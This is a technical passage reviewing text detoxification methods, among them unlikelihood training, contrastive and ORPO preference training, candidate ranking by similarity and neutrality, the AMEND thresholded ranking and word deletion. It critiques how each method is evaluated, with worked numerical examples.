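### Penalising the copied input

Unlikelihood training directly penalises copying the input, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only makes the human rewrite more probable. If the model gives a penalised word probability p, unlikelihood training adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), which grows as p approaches 1.

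Applying this penalty to the whole toxic sentence would most strongly discourage the model from producing the words that a good rewrite should keep. Suppose a model that mostly copies gives "idiot" a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 11 words of the mayor sentence 0.99. The penalty is 2.3 for "idiot" and 4.6 for each of the words that belong in the rewrite, such as "bridge", which adds up to about 51 for all 11.

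COUNT, a method by Pour and colleagues (2023) that Wang lists among earlier approaches, avoids this by contrasting the human rewrite with the copied input. The two sentences are identical up to the insult, so the words before it have the same probability in both and cancel out. At the insult, training raises the probability of "person" relative to "idiot". The words after it nearly cancel as well, so the training signal comes almost entirely from the edit.

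The usefulness of the contrast depends on the quality of the pair. If a crowd worker replaced a neutral word with a euphemism or dropped a clause, the method pushes the model away from the original wording there too. The model could therefore leave fewer insults but make more unnecessary edits, especially with pairs as uneven as those in ParaDetox.

### Training on preferred rewrites

Rykov and colleagues used a similar contrast, with the model's own rewrites on both sides. Their fine-tuned mT0 wrote several candidates for each toxic sentence. They multiplied each candidate's similarity to the source by its score for neutrality, called the best one "chosen" and the others "rejected", and continued training with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). Its loss is

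L = −log P(y⁺) − β log σ(log [odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)]), with odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)),

where y⁺ is the chosen rewrite, y⁻ a rejected one and P the average probability per token (a geometric mean). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss. The second shrinks as the chosen rewrite pulls ahead. If the model gives the two rewrites 0.6 and 0.5, the odds ratio is 1.5 and −log σ is 0.51. At 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 6 and −log σ is 0.15. Rykov and colleagues set β, the weight of this second term, to 0.1.

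Average J rose from 0.515 to 0.523, with gains of 0.003 to 0.013 in every language. These gains are small, and the team got them by training on candidates generated from the contest's own test sentences, though without the human references. A detoxifier in real use can't train in advance on the comments it will rewrite. Human raters scored only the final system, so it is unknown whether people would notice the difference.

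Some of the preference data also reinforces errors. In two of the four examples the paper prints, the chosen rewrite has a meaning error that the rejected one avoids.

| Original | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The writer hopes that Turks are "not dumb enough" to hand something over | States as a fact that they are "not naive enough" | Keeps the hope, misspelled as "hopefuly" |
| The writer insults somebody called Nat | Calls him Nate | Keeps the name Nat |

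An embedding-based similarity score barely changes when a rewrite drops "hopefully" or adds a letter to a name. mT0 then trains on the rewrites chosen with this score as if they were the better ones.

### Ranking finished rewrites

The same score can pick the final output without further training. Rykov and colleagues generated ten candidates with diverse beam search, which penalises candidates for resembling each other. They kept the five most probable and submitted the one with the highest product of similarity and neutrality.

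Ranking helps when at least one candidate is good and gets the top score, but it also gives the classifier more chances to be wrong. Suppose the model can't detoxify a particular insult, so every candidate is still toxic, and the classifier wrongly passes 5% of toxic sentences. With one candidate, the chance of a wrongly passed output is 5%. With 20 independent candidates, the chance that the classifier passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the ranking will then choose a wrongly passed candidate over those correctly rejected. Real candidates resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of candidates.

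Gusev tested the RUSSE-2022 toxicity classifier with small edits that shouldn't change its label. Typos in toxic words changed the label in 24.2% of tests, and putting capitalised sentences in lower case changed it in 73.9%. A system that ranks rewrites with this classifier could easily place a misspelled insult above a correctly spelled one.

Gusev also compared the classifier's output with crowd workers' labels for 3,642 texts from the evaluation of his rewrites, and it matched the labels 86.4% of the time. Only 355 of the texts were labelled toxic, so calling them all non-toxic would have matched 90.3% of the time. These texts were difficult, but a ranking system has to choose among texts like these.

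When Gusev ranked several of the lewis system's candidates by automatic measures, the automatic scores improved but the human scores did not. The generator had produced outputs that were "wrong for humans but good for automatic metrics". The same thing happened to the ruT5-large team in Logacheva and colleagues' evaluation.

| System | Candidates | Ranked by | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruT5-large, RUSSE-2022 | 20 | Automatic J | J of 0.60, against 0.61 for plain ruT5 |
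| lewis variants | Several | Automatic measures | No improvement |
| mT0, Rykov and colleagues | 5 | Similarity times neutrality | J of 0.74, no unranked version rated |
| Gemma, 2025 | 3 | J against a human reference | None |
| Tatoxa, 2026 | 180 | Neutrality and similarity | None |

Both results that allow a comparison are negative. The ruT5-large team also changed the model's size, so these results don't prove that ranking is useless. But all five systems used measures that were the same as, or close to, those later used to score them, so their gains in automatic scores are weak evidence of quality.

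### Setting a minimum for meaning

Wang's AMEND changes the ranking rule. Many systems add up separate scores for toxicity, meaning and fluency, so a very good score on one can make up for a terrible score on another. AMEND first rejects any candidate with a meaning score below 0.72 or a fluency score below 0.70, then ranks the rest by

U = 0.55(1 − T) + 0.30S + 0.15F,

where T is toxicity, S meaning and F fluency. Take two invented candidates for the sentence about the mayor. "Everyone deserves respect" scores T = 0, S = 0.10 and F = 1, which gives U = 0.73. A faithful but still rather harsh rewrite scores T = 0.45, S = 0.90 and F = 0.95, which gives 0.715. Without the minimum, the platitude wins. With it, the platitude is out before the ranking starts.

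However, AMEND can again leave toxicity in the text, because it keeps the current version when every candidate fails to meet a minimum.

The candidates come from three instructions: edit as little as possible, change the tone, or paraphrase. In 276 decisions, AMEND picked the minimal edit 157 times, the change of tone 99 times and the paraphrase 20 times. Choosing among all three gave an automatic joint score of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single instruction.

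More rounds of criticism hardly helped. In one of Wang's examples, the toxicity score fell to 0.08 in the first round and rose back to 0.78 in the second. The final version therefore allows one repair, and keeps it only if it lowers toxicity or leaves fewer toxic words without raising toxicity. This version scored 0.660 on a new set of 100 sentences, compared with 0.611 for the version with more rounds. It also needed 28.4% fewer calls to the model.

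These scores come from a word list and from word overlap with a human rewrite, neither of which AMEND used to choose its output. That makes the gain more believable than one measured with the networks that did the ranking. But the word list has the usual gaps, and Wang reports no human ratings.

### Deleting what the model leaves behind

Sushko's mT0 sometimes left in a swear word that it could have simply deleted, so Sushko ran every output through Delete. The combined system came fourth in the human evaluation, with an average J of 0.71. Again, nobody rated the model's outputs without Delete.

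Deleting listed words from the model's output guarantees that none of them survive, which fine-tuning cannot do. But deletion can leave the same fragments as the Delete baseline, and no model runs afterwards to repair them. The ruT5-clean team, whose system ranked first in the human evaluation at RUSSE-2022, instead used a second editing network to clean up the output.

Neither step helps much with a milder insult. In one of Sushko's German examples, the writer says that some people are by nature "so dumm" (so stupid), and the system changed this to "so naiv" (so naive). The 2025 entry *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* combined a word list with a gating classifier, and it still let through the question about the size of somebody's breasts.
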